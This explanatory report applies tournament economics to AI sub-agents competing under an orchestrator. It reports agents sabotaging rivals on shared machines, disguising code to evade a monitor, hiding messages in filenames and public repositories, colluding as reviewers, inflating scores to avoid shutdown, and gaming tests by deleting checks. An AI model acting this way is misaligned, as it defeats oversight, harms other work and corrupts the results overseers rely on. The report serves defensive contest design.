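A contestant has no selfish reason to mark rivals down if its ratings can't affect its own chance of winning. Researchers call a rule that guarantees this impartial. Ignoring the scores that contestants give themselves doesn't make a rule impartial, because a contestant can still move up by giving low scores to whoever is ahead of it.

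One impartial rule splits the contestants into groups that judge each other's work. Suppose sub-agents A to F have each written a repair for the logout test. The orchestrator randomly puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. Each agent ranks the other group's three repairs, giving 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and none to the third. The repair with the most points in each group advances, and a coin toss picks the winner.

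How A ranks D, E and F can change which of them goes through, but it can't improve A's own chances. Those three alone decide whether A leads its group, and if it does, the coin toss gives it an even chance against any opponent.

Replacing the coin toss with a better-informed final would bring back the incentive to cheat. If a neutral judge compared the two finalists, A would have a reason to rank the weakest of D, E and F first, so as to face it in the final. If the finalist with more points won, A would have a reason to spread its group's points so that no opponent had many.

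If all the rankings are honest and accurate, the coin toss in effect picks a group at random, and the orchestrator gets the best of that group's three repairs instead of the best of all six. The best of the six wins half the time, the second best 30%, the third best 15% and the fourth best 5%.

Another impartial arrangement is a jury, in which one or more of the six agents give up their chance of winning and judge the rest. The table uses the assumption from the first best-of-N example that each attempt has a 30% chance of being good.

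| Rule | Attempts the winner is chosen from | Chance of a good repair |
|---|---|---|
| All six compete, perfect outside judge | 6 | 88% |
| One juror, five contestants | 5 | 83% |
| Two jurors, four contestants | 4 | 76% |
| Two groups of three, coin toss | 3 | 66% |

More judges can partly make up for fewer candidates, because the judges' errors may cancel out. Suppose each judge recognises a good repair four times out of five when there is one, and the judges err independently. At least two out of three judges will then recognise it 90% of the time. That would bring the two-group rule to about 59% and the single juror to about 67%, so the juror still does better. If the judges are copies that make the same mistakes, three are no better than one.

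This suggests that an orchestrator rarely needs contestants to judge one another. A profession or a village may have few people who know enough to judge and don't want the prize, which is why Olckers and Walsh's examples include research grants and aid for the poor. An orchestrator can start another sub-agent to judge and never let it compete. The juror in the table doesn't even have to write a repair.

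If the contestants do have to judge, even an inaccurate impartial rule may be better than an open vote. If all six ranked one another and each reversed its honest ranking, the worst repair would win. Olckers and Walsh describe a laboratory experiment in which many people reversed their rankings when encouraged to manipulate them, although this didn't help them. Putting their closest rivals at the bottom and their most distant ones at the top would have worked better, and most learned to do this with practice.

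Mathematicians have also studied what impartial rules can guarantee in the worst case when contestants nominate one another for a prize. As Olckers and Walsh recount, Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed in 2011 that an impartial rule must use chance to guarantee the winner any fixed share of the most popular contestant's nominations. One such rule splits the contestants randomly into two groups, tosses a coin to choose which group the winner comes from, and counts only nominations from the other group. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular contestant, because about half of that contestant's nominations come from the other group and the coin picks that contestant's group half the time.

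Fischer and Klimm later raised the guarantee to a half. Their rule puts the contestants in random order and goes through them one at a time, counting only nominations from contestants earlier in the order. A contestant's nomination counts only once that contestant can no longer win.

No impartial rule can guarantee more than a half if contestants may decline to nominate anyone. Suppose there are only two contestants, A and B, and each nominates the other. At least one of them, say A, wins no more than half the time. If A withdraws its nomination, its chance of winning must stay the same, because the rule is impartial. B therefore still wins at least half the time, even though nobody nominates it any more.

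The organiser can do better if the number of prizes is flexible. Olckers and Walsh give the example of a runner-up who could win by changing one nomination. Giving that runner-up a second prize removes the temptation. An orchestrator could similarly keep two repairs for further testing.

### Why favours and coalitions survive

An impartial rule prevents a contestant's ratings from affecting its own chances. This removes one reason to lie but doesn't give the contestant a reason to be honest. It might rank the others carefully, rank them at random to save tokens, or help an agent it likes. Olckers and Walsh report that business owners in India ranked their friends and relatives higher, especially when the rankings affected who received a grant. The models that inflated scores to prevent a shutdown would still be free to do so under an impartial rule.

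Two contestants in different groups can also trade favours. Suppose everyone agrees that B's repair is the best in the first group, A's is second and C's is the worst. In an honest vote, B gets 6 points, A gets 3 and C none, so A can't win. Now suppose D promises to help A by ranking A first, C second and B last.

| | Points from D | Points from E | Points from F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
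| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B now tie. If the orchestrator breaks ties at random, A has a 50% chance of leading its group and a 25% chance of winning the contest. If D is second best in its own group, A can do the same for D. A and D then each go from no chance of winning to 25%, and the best repair in each group drops from 50% to 25%.

The impartial rule even makes such a deal easier to keep. In an ordinary vote, A would reduce its own chance of winning by giving D a high score, but under this rule it doesn't. Two agents in the same group can't trade favours this way because neither rates the other, but two allies among six agents have a 60% chance of being in different groups.

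Language models do keep deals to support one another's work, at least in simulations. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences in which some reviewer agents were instructed to support one another's papers. In most of the simulated conferences, these agents gave their allies' papers the top score more than 90% of the time. They scored those papers about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers did. This had only a modest effect on the conference as a whole, but two points could easily decide a contest with one winner. Because the agents were following instructions, the experiment shows how much a coalition can distort scores, but not how often one would form.

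Choosing judges at random from a large pool makes it less likely that an ally will be among them. *When Reviews Gate Access* gives a formula for the expected number of allies who judge an entry:

E = judges per entry × number of allies / number of other agents in the pool

When judges are assigned at random, the chance that at least one of an agent's allies judges its entry lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E, where E is the expected number of allies among the entry's judges. With two judges per entry and one ally, the chance is 40% in a pool of six agents and 2% in a pool of 100, so random assignment protects a large conference against collusion much better than it protects a small tournament.

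The protection disappears if judges can ask for particular entries. In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion when assignment was random. When the organisers granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally's paper, the figure was 71%. An orchestrator that lets sub-agents pick which repairs to review would make the same kind of collusion possible.

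Alon and his co-authors also proved that no rule for voting on a fixed number of winners can both prevent groups of contestants from manipulating the vote and choose good winners. An organiser worried about coalitions can try to discourage or detect them, but can't rely on the voting rule alone.

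## Prize and ranking rules that limit the damage

Besides deciding who votes, an organiser decides what winning is worth, how many contestants can win and who competes against whom. Economists and computer scientists have proposed rules for each of these decisions, mostly for employees or forecasters. Kanchi tested one such rule on AI agents by changing whether an agent's reward depended on its rival's score. The works proposing the other rules support them with proofs, experiments on people or forecasting data, not with tests on AI agents.

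### A smaller prize, or no contest

Lazear proposed reducing sabotage by narrowing the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's. This helps only if sabotage falls faster than effort. In the earlier worked example, halving the gap halved effort, sabotage and the organiser's net result.

Suppose the marginal cost of sabotage starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 with each point. With prizes of 10 and 0, a point is worth 1 to each contestant, so each chooses an effort of 1 and sabotage of 1, which cancel out. With prizes of 7.5 and 2.5, a point is worth only 0.5. Effort falls to 0.5, but sabotage stops, so each contestant's result rises from 0 to 0.5.

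Spanish football widened the gap between winning and losing when it raised the reward for a win from two league points to three. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study which found that teams then fielded more attackers and defenders and committed more fouls.

An orchestrator can narrow the gap between winning and losing by merging parts of several attempts or by letting the runners-up keep running. As in the earlier examples, a narrower gap doesn't affect a sub-agent with a fixed token budget that it can't save, the share of effort that goes into metric gaming, or an agreement among sub-agents to slack off.

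A narrower gap between prizes also reduces effort, so the economists Drago and Turnbull proposed in 1991 that organisers facing serious sabotage should drop the tournament and motivate people in some other way. In Kanchi's experiment, AI agents seldom interfered with each other when their reward depended only on their own results, but some still did. People in Charness and colleagues' experiment sabotaged each other for rank alone, so the organiser should probably not show contestants a ranking either. Dropping the tournament also removes the protection that ranking gives against luck that affects all contestants alike.

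An orchestrator that needs one repair still has to choose among five. If it always merges exactly one and every contestant wants its own merged, their chances add up to 100%, so whenever one contestant drops out, another gains. The orchestrator can make the choice matter less by treating every sub-agent the same afterwards, whichever repair it merges. Otherwise, it has to make sure that contestants who gain from damage to a rival can't cause that damage.

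### Several winners and one loser

An organiser can also reward everyone except the contestant in last place. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit this idea to an unpublished 2003 paper by the economist Yumoto. Contestants then need to beat only one rival, so they attack whoever is easiest to push into last place.

In the earlier example, A has an ability of 3 and B and C have 1 each. Each contestant's probability of winning first place is proportional to its ability, and the remaining two compete for second place in the same way. C can halve one rival's ability.

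| C's choice | C's chance of first place | C's chance of avoiding last place |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 20% | 55% |
| Halve A's ability | 29% | 61% |
| Halve B's ability | 22% | 69% |

C does best to attack A when there is a single prize, but B when there is a single loser. The single-loser rule suits an orchestrator that keeps only the best attempt, because damage to a weak attempt matters little to the result. It also removes a reason for the strongest contestants to stay away or hide an early lead. Huang and colleagues similarly found that awarding several prizes can help an organiser identify the best contestant when contestants sabotage each other.

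The rule also discourages gambling. In the earlier example, a contestant that submits the risky rewrite against four cautious repairs finishes last 60% of the time, compared with 20% if it submits a cautious repair too. A contestant that submits the poor change with a persuasive explanation also finishes last 60% of the time. The orchestrator therefore gets work worth 90 points instead of 20, but it also loses risky attempts that might have succeeded.

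Splitting a prize among several winners can weaken the incentive to work more than the incentive to destroy a rival's work. If five equal contestants compete for a fixed total prize and luck is symmetric, dividing it equally among four winners gives each contestant only a quarter of the incentive to work that a single prize would. The incentive for small acts of sabotage also falls to a quarter, but the incentive to destroy a rival's work completely stays the same. Eliminating one rival raises a contestant's chance of getting one of the four shares from 80% to 100%, which adds 5% of the total prize to its expected winnings. With a single prize, the chance of winning would rise from 20% to 25%, which adds the same amount. A sub-agent that can delete a rival's database may therefore gain as much from doing so when the prize is split.

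Four of the five contestants could also agree on which one should lose and then stop working. Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the share of winners in their experiment on people, but sabotage there harmed every opponent at once, so the experiment couldn't show whether saboteurs change their target.

### A minimum standard for winning

The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films, required the winner to be at least 10% more accurate than Netflix's own algorithm. In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) worked out where to set such a threshold to get the most effort from contestants. They used Lazear and Rosen's model with the added condition that a contestant receives a prize only if its result also meets the standard.

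When luck follows a bell curve, the best standard is the result that a typical contestant achieves. Results cluster most densely there, so a little extra effort is most likely to make the difference between missing the standard and meeting it. Extra effort matters less when the standard is so low that almost everyone meets it or so high that almost no one can.

Drugov and colleagues didn't include sabotage, but the same model shows how a standard affects it. The table assumes that each contestant's luck has a standard deviation of 1 and that the winner takes the whole prize. It gives the value per point of a small gain, as a share of the prize.

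| | No standard | Standard at the typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, adding to one's own result | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Two contestants, taking from the rival | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Five contestants, adding to one's own result | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Five contestants, taking from one rival | 0.058 | 0.052 |

With two contestants, the standard makes work more valuable and halves the value of sabotage, because a rival that fails the standard is no longer a threat. With five contestants, the best of the four rivals passes 94% of the time, so the standard changes little.

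The organiser can go further and give every contestant that passes the same fixed reward. Drugov and colleagues proved that this produces the most effort when luck has heavy tails, meaning that a contestant occasionally gets an enormous lucky break. A prize for first place would then mostly reward luck. When luck has thin tails, as in a bell curve, a single prize for the best qualifying result produces more effort.

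Fixed rewards also make sabotage pointless, as long as the reward doesn't depend on how many contestants pass. Drugov and colleagues suggest that an organiser with one indivisible prize could award it at random to someone who has passed. That would again give contestants that can harm each other a reason to do so, since removing one qualifier raises the others' chances in the draw.

A standard discourages slacking, because idle contestants may all miss it. But if the organiser sets the standard from past results, contestants have a reason to do badly together now so that they face an easier standard later. A standard also doesn't prevent metric gaming, since a contestant can reach it by deleting the failing check. And it gives honest contestants no reason to improve their work after they pass.

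Sometimes no contestant meets a fixed standard. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless cars, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles. If the standard is set at the typical result and luck follows a bell curve, everyone fails about 3% of the time with five contestants and 25% of the time with two. Kanchi's test of rewards for an agent's own result resembles a fixed standard, since each release had to meet a deadline, but it didn't combine a standard with a prize for rank.

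### A benchmark that contestants can't touch

A firm can make internal candidates compete with outsiders. Chen (2005), in *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device*, showed that this makes sabotage less rewarding relative to productive work, because an employee can sabotage only colleagues, while good work also helps them beat the outsiders.

For an orchestrator, the outsider could be a repair from a separate machine or another model. The outsider protects most when one command can damage every rival on the shared server. The table assumes that all attempts are equally good and a saboteur destroys the work of the four other contestants on its server.

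| Outside attempts | Chance of winning before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 33 points |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 7 points |

Chen also found that external recruitment can prevent workers from colluding or shirking. Two sub-agents that agree to submit a quick retry instead of fixing a timing fault can't share the prize if an outsider has found the fault. The outsider must be working on the task, because if the benchmark is an old repair that contestants can read, they may aim to do only slightly better.

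The organiser pays for the extra attempts, and every insider has a smaller chance of winning, so it may put in less effort. An honest outsider can't correct a bad metric, because a contestant that games the score will beat the outsider. If the orchestrator can easily isolate one attempt, it may be simpler to isolate them all. A benchmark is more useful when the contestants have to share something, such as a server that the orchestrator can't copy. Chen's result is theoretical and concerns employees.

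### Ranking agents apart from those they can harm

Oesterheld's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes a different solution for tournaments in which people submit programs to play games against one another. Such tournaments usually make every program play every other and rank them by total score. Suppose a program can secretly lower its opponent's score by 100 points without changing its own. If the organiser paid each entrant in proportion to its own score, the program's author would gain nothing from the attack. If the organiser rewards rank, the attack may move the program above its opponent, and could be worthwhile even if the program had to give up a few points to make it.

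Oesterheld would divide the competing programs randomly into groups A and B. Every program in A plays every program in B, but none from its own group. The organiser then ranks each group separately. A program gains nothing when its opponent does badly, since the two never appear in the same ranking.

An orchestrator could apply this to six coding agents that have to share three test databases. Each database would serve one agent from group A and one from group B. If an agent deleted its neighbour's login sessions, it would change the ranking in the other group but not its own position. This meets the earlier requirement that the agent causing the damage does not gain from it.

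The design makes rankings less precise. With 40 entrants, each program faces 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes the random error in its average score about 40% larger. It also produces two winners. If the orchestrator compares their scores to choose one, each agent again has a reason to harm the strongest agents in the other group. Choosing by coin toss removes that incentive but often discards the best repair.

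Oesterheld notes that others can restore the incentive by publishing a combined ranking, if entrants value its prestige. A training algorithm that compared the scores of all six coding agents would have the same effect. The organiser could publish only the order within each group, but then nobody would know whether second place was close, so a near-win would bring less recognition. That could encourage riskier entries. Publishing each score relative to the group's best would not be a safe compromise, because if similar programs entered both groups, readers could use them to work out the original scores.

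If agents have memory, A1 might persuade B1 to treat A2 badly when they meet later, which would benefit A1 because A2 is in its own ranking. A1 could help B1 in return without lowering its own rank. The split therefore removes the incentive to harm opponents directly but makes it easy to trade favours between groups, much as it does with peer ratings. It has no effect on metric gaming. Oesterheld supports the design with an argument and reports no trial of it.

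### Prizes shared by the whole team

Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, examined teams whose members sabotage one another to get the owner to adopt a pay scheme that favours the saboteur. An owner who commits to paying everyone the same removes this incentive to sabotage, even if some members contribute more.

Equal shares also encourage members to free-ride on each other's work. If five members divide the value of each extra point equally, the member who produces it gets only a fifth. The table shows each agent's result after effort and sabotage. It uses the costs from the original worked example and assumes a point of effort is worth 1 to a contestant in the contest, or to the team as a whole.

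| | Contest | Shared prize |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five agents, each act harms one rival | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| Five agents, each act harms all rivals | −1 | 0.2 |

Sharing the prize is a poor choice when five agents have to attack each other individually, but a much better one when an agent can harm all the others with a single command. The table may overstate the loss from free-riding for sub-agents, because a sub-agent that can't keep unused tokens has no reason to leave work to the others, unless its training or instructions favour brevity.

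Drago and colleagues (1996), in *A Collective Tournament*, proposed having whole workplaces compete instead of individual workers. Colleagues would then gain by helping each other, and the rivalry between workplaces would discourage free-riding. The scheme produces the ideal outcome only under conditions they call fairly restrictive. An orchestrator could similarly run two isolated teams of three, though it would probably get fewer independent ideas than from six separate agents.

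Teammates also share the benefit of an inflated score, so none has a reason to report another for gaming the metric. The closest evidence on AI agents is Anthropic's game-building experiment, which had a common goal and no reported sabotage, but it didn't compare these agents with agents competing for a prize.

### A lottery weighted by score

Awarding a forecasting prize to the highest scorer can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and chosen his own to maximise his chance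 of a prize.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that no rule without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any probability, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. They proposed a lottery in which each of n contestants wins with probability

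1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the scoring method must ensure that forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting honestly. An organiser could apply the same formula to the share of test runs that pass. The table does this for the five logout repairs, before and after B interferes with A's test data.

| Repair | Score | Chance of winning | Score after interference | Chance of winning |
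|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 30% | 0.3 | 18% |
| B | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 23% |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 23% |
| D | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3 | 18% |
| E | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3 | 18% |

If the highest score won, sabotage would raise B's chance from zero to 50%, because B would tie with C. In the lottery, B gains only 3 percentage points, so sabotage still helps, but much less. Gambling doesn't help at all, because only the average score matters. Against four cautious repairs that pass 90 of 100 runs, the risky rewrite would have a 10% chance of winning instead of 20%.

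Under this lottery, the best repair in the example wins only 30% of the time, and no contestant's chance can exceed 2/n, or 40% with five contestants. The incentive to do extra work is also weaker, since raising a score by 0.1 adds only two percentage points to the chance of winning. The lottery doesn't deter collusion, because contestants who all slack equally keep the same chances. Gaming the metric also still works, since a gamed score improves a contestant's chance as much as an equally high legitimate one.

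Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest running a separate lottery for each event and giving the overall prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 100 lotteries with the original scores, A would win 30 on average and B and C 20 each, so A would usually finish first. But choosing the top scorer more reliably would also make sabotage more profitable. After B's interference, B and C would average 23 wins each, more than anyone else.

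Many forecasts may be needed before the best contestant reliably wins. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) showed that the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants, which is fewer than first estimated. Awarding the prize to the contestant with the highest score requires far fewer forecasts if everyone is honest. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), this rule remains the most popular despite its known faults.

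Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WOMAC* that no meaningful competition had ever used the lottery, as far as they knew. They suggest a rule without chance that scores each forecast against a weighted combination of the other contestants' forecasts, using actual outcomes to set the weights. If an event with a true probability of 5% happened, a forecaster who said 6% would score badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, scores from this method predicted performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. They acknowledge that the method's incentives are hard to analyse. Allies might also be able to shift the combined forecast in their favour.

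### Prizes when the organiser doesn't know how luck works

The best division of a prize depends on how luck is distributed, which an orchestrator running a new kind of task won't know. Drugov and Ryvkin (2026), in *Robust Tournaments*, looked for the division that guarantees the most effort when the organiser knows only an upper limit on the entropy of luck, a measure of how spread out it is.

In their method, a hypothetical adversary sees the prizes and then chooses the kind of luck that discourages effort most. If the whole prize goes to the winner, the adversary can make close finishes for first place rare, so extra effort seldom changes who wins. The organiser's best response is to spread the incentives across the ranking, so the adversary has no single weak point to exploit. With five contestants, the winner gets 69% of the total, second and third place get 13% each, fourth gets 5% and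 last gets nothing.

With many contestants, the prize for rank r approaches

(1/(n − 1)) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1))

For 20 contestants, the formula gives about 19% to first place, 13% to second, 11% to third and 4% to tenth. This is probably too little for the winner, since for ten contestants the formula gives first place 31%, whereas the exact solution gives 43%.

Giving the whole prize to the winner is nearly as good in a contest of three, where the worst-case loss of effort is about 7% if the cost of effort is quadratic. The loss can reach 35.5% with four contestants and 98.9% with ten. These figures assume the most unfavourable luck, so ordinary contests may lose much less.

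Drugov and Ryvkin assume that contestants can't sabotage each other. Last place still earns nothing, so pushing an equal rival into last place is worth as much, on average, as it is when the winner takes everything. The schedule also rewards gamed scores as readily as honest ones, and the total prize stays the same if contestants agree to slack off. An orchestrator can use the schedule to divide computing power among contestants, but not to choose which repair to merge, because it can't merge 69% of a repair.

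### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule differs from a winner-take-all contest. The last column gives the kind of evidence for each rule.

| Rule | Effort | Sabotage | Metric gaming | Collusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower prize spread | Falls | Falls, sometimes faster than effort | Less of it, but the same share of effort | Deals to slack survive | Theory, people |
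| Reward for own result only | Depends on the reward | Little reason for it | Unchanged | No gain from slacking together | Theory, AI agents in a simulation |
| All win except the last | Falls sharply | Moves to the weakest | Fewer gambles on the judge | Contestants can choose a loser | Mostly theory |
| Best result above a standard | Rises with two contestants, hardly changes with five | Falls with two, hardly changes with five | Moves to the threshold | Slacking becomes risky | Theory |
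| Fixed reward for all who pass | No reason to exceed the standard | No gain | Moves to the threshold | Slacking becomes risky | Theory, similar test on AI agents |
| Outside benchmark | May fall | Falls, even if one act harms all insiders | Unchanged | Harder | Theory |
| Two groups | Little change | No direct gain | Unchanged | Favours between groups become cheap | Argument |
| Prize shared by the team | Falls if effort is costly | No gain | Teammates may cover it up | Free-riding | Theory, AI teams without a comparison |
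| Lottery weighted by score | Falls | Pays much less | Gambling stops, inflated scores still pay | Deals to slack survive | Theory |
| Prizes for unknown luck | Protected in the worst case | Destroying an equal rival's work still pays | Unchanged | Deals to slack survive | Theory |

### Five coding agents with a test suite

The orchestrator can measure logout repairs objectively, so it doesn't need to reward sub-agents by rank. It can accept any repair that passes at least 95 of 100 test runs and treat every sub-agent that meets this standard alike. In the brief, it should ask each sub-agent to write a repair that passes, not to get its own change merged. It can then pick one of the accepted repairs at random, or pick the shortest.

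This rule also reduces the damage from a flawed test. In the earlier example, 30% of attempts were good and 2% exploited a flaw that gave them the highest score. If both kinds meet the standard and the orchestrator picks among them at random, it will choose a good one 30 times out of 32.

| Attempts | Good repair, highest score wins | Good repair, random choice among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
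| 5 | 76% | 80% |
| 20 | 67% | 94% |
| 50 | 36% | 94% |

Extra attempts no longer make the outcome worse, because an attempt that exploits the flaw can't outrank an honest one. But the orchestrator now treats a repair that passes 95 runs the same as one that passes all 100. If that difference matters, the orchestrator should raise the standard instead of bringing back a prize for first place. The standard won't help if deleting a check becomes common, because most of the repairs that pass will then be bad.

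If the agents still behave as though they wanted their own repair merged, each can gain from a rival's failure even when the choice is random. Adding a few attempts from a separate machine would reduce that gain. A lottery weighted by score makes little sense here because it would often merge a repair that had scored worse on the tests.

### Twenty agents proposing research ideas

Research ideas have no test suite. A minimum standard can exclude some of them, such as those already published, but it can't show which of the rest are good. The organiser therefore has to compare ideas, and if the agents also criticise each other's proposals, they can use those criticisms to sabotage their rivals.

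Two groups of ten suit this case well. Each agent would criticise only ideas from the other group, and a judge that isn't competing would rank each group separately. The organiser could then take forward the top three from each group without comparing the groups. If the judge ranks accurately, this always keeps the three best ideas of the twenty. It keeps the fourth best 91% of the time, the fifth best 75% and the sixth best 56%, so on average it loses fewer than one of the six best. The split does much more harm if the organiser can pursue only one idea.

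The organiser also has to decide how to divide the computing power for follow-up work. If the agents behave as though they wanted it, Drugov and Ryvkin's schedule for ten contestants would give 43% of each group's share to the top idea, about 12% to each of the next three, smaller amounts to the others and nothing to the last. This schedule guards against unfamiliar kinds of luck in the judging. If the agents don't care about computing power, the organiser should spend it where it expects to learn most.

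None of these rules prevents agents from learning the judge's preferences. The organiser could mix in a few unlabelled ideas from people or an isolated model to see whether the twenty agents do any better. It could also set aside a tenth of the follow-up budget for randomly chosen ideas that the judge rejected, to check whether the ranking predicts success.

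## Isolation, information and monitoring

Prize rules change what a contestant gains by cheating. An orchestrator can also take away the means to cheat, hide the information that makes cheating tempting, or monitor for cheating and punish it. The evidence on these measures comes from economic theory, experiments on people, and studies of AI agents in simulations, shared projects and security tests. None of it comes from a tournament that an orchestrator ran among its sub-agents.

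### Removing the opportunity

Separate workspaces don't prevent sabotage if contestants can still interfere with one another through something they share. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, the copies had separate computers, but they also had administrator rights on a shared one. They used those rights to disable one another's user accounts and to run scripts that kept finding and killing rival programs. Ordinary accounts, which can change only their owners' files, would have prevented both.

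In the logout contest, each contestant should therefore have its own copy of the test database and the test server, with passwords that work only on those copies. Chowdhury and Gürtler attribute a similar idea to Lazear, who suggested that firms place competing employees in different locations. Separate offices are expensive, but an orchestrator usually needs only more disk space and computing time to isolate its contestants.

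Contestants shouldn't be able to change the scoring code either. The orchestrator could accept only their changes to the login code, apply these to a clean copy of the project with the original tests, and run the tests on a machine that no contestant can reach. Deleting the check that sometimes fails would then not affect the score. These steps protect the measure from tampering but don't improve it, because a contestant could still hide a retry in the login code itself.

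Some resources are too scarce for each contestant to have its own copy. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. An orchestrator can prevent this by giving each contestant a fixed share of machine time. The software should also stop agents from cancelling each other's jobs, which the software in Kanchi's simulation allowed.

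Channels that nobody meant to open are harder to close. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents left one another messages in the filenames of an internal package manager, a tool for installing software libraries. OpenAI cleared this message board without recognizing it, and the agents later rebuilt it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories. An orchestrator can make shared libraries read-only, block access to public sites that accept uploads, and, after each run, wipe any space that contestants can write to.

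### What isolated agents can't learn from one another

Isolation also stops agents from sharing useful discoveries. Anthropic measured the effect on a cooperative rather than competitive task, a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents the same prompt and a forum, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone on assigned sections of the code. The table shows the results for the model Mythos Preview.

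| | Coordinating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but roughly half of these were in places the separate agents had not been looking, outside the core directories. Within the core directories, the coordinating agents found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' 3.2. Much of their lead may therefore come from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Communication may also have helped, since the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

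Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The separate agents found nine that the coordinating agents missed, even though the coordinating agents used four times as many tokens. An orchestrator that wants as many different findings as possible has a reason to use both methods.

Isolation probably does less harm when the orchestrator needs only one good repair, because agents that share early ideas may all pursue the same bad idea. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light. The agents could talk, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

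Agents that talk to each other don't always use each other's information. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts that all four had favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models.

An orchestrator could therefore run one round in isolation, check what the contestants found, and put the confirmed cause of the fault in the brief for a second round. Checking matters because rivals have a reason to mislead one another. In another Anthropic test, one of an agent's four sources lied at a rate that varied between runs. Mythos 5 made about 85% of its decisions correctly even when that source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

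### What contestants should know

Hiding the standings protects whoever is ahead. In Gürtler and Münster's three-player game, a player who was visibly one step ahead was certain to lose. If nobody could see the others' positions and each player pushed back a rival at random, the leader would win five times in eight, with ties settled by a coin toss.

*Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) presents a model of sabotage in tournaments and an experiment on people. As Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the experiment, contestants competed in groups of three and directed more sabotage at whoever was leading before the final round. People worked less early on because they expected this. They worked harder early on when the organiser kept the interim results secret.

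Secrecy about interim scores works best as a fixed rule. In *Feedback in Tournaments under Commitment Problems*, Gürtler and Harbring had 180 students in Cologne play contests in which an organiser could reveal the interim score to two contestants. There was no sabotage. A wide gap discouraged both contestants, so organisers were more likely to reveal the score when it was close. Contestants treated silence as bad news and worked less, particularly when they knew that the organiser could have told them the score. An orchestrator can avoid this by stating in every brief that no contestant will see interim scores, and making no exceptions.

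Contestants may still recognise a strong rival from earlier contests. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest regularly bringing in newcomers of unknown ability. An orchestrator can go further by starting every contest with fresh copies that have no names and no memory.

Letting contestants watch one another may help by allowing them to punish a saboteur. In experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, people retaliated, and the threat discouraged sabotage. But they could retaliate only if they knew who the saboteur was and would meet them again, and the same conditions help contestants enforce an agreement to slack off. Retaliation can also provoke more retaliation until everybody is worse off. Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* reports on two experiments by Hannan, Towry and Zhang, who found that mutual monitoring can lead employees either to collude or to compete harder.

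AI agents might also punish the wrong rival. Some copies in Anthropic's experiment disguised harmful code as another copy's work. One Opus 4.6 copy, which was writing the program in Rust, planned to make its version identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript copy's monitoring script would leave it alone.

Firms may have to rely on colleagues to notice sabotage, because a manager can't watch everyone. An orchestrator can record every command the contestants run, store the record where they can't alter it, and punish saboteurs itself. It then has little reason to let contestants see what the others are doing.

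### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier worked example, the winner gets 10, a point taken from the rival is worth 1, and each contestant chooses 0.5 units of sabotage. Suppose that the orchestrator catches each unit with probability 0.1 and imposes a penalty F. The penalty adds 0.1F to the marginal cost of sabotage, so a contestant chooses the amount s at which

2s + 0.1F = 1

A penalty of 5 cuts sabotage to 0.25, and stopping it takes a penalty of at least 10, which equals the whole prize. Effort stays at 1. If the orchestrator catches only one unit of sabotage in 50, the penalty has to be 50 to stop it.

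False alarms weaken deterrence. If the orchestrator mistakenly penalises honest contestants 5% of the time, and one unit of sabotage raises the chance of a penalty to 10%, that unit adds only five percentage points to the risk. To deter it, the penalty would have to be 20 times what the contestant gains from that unit.

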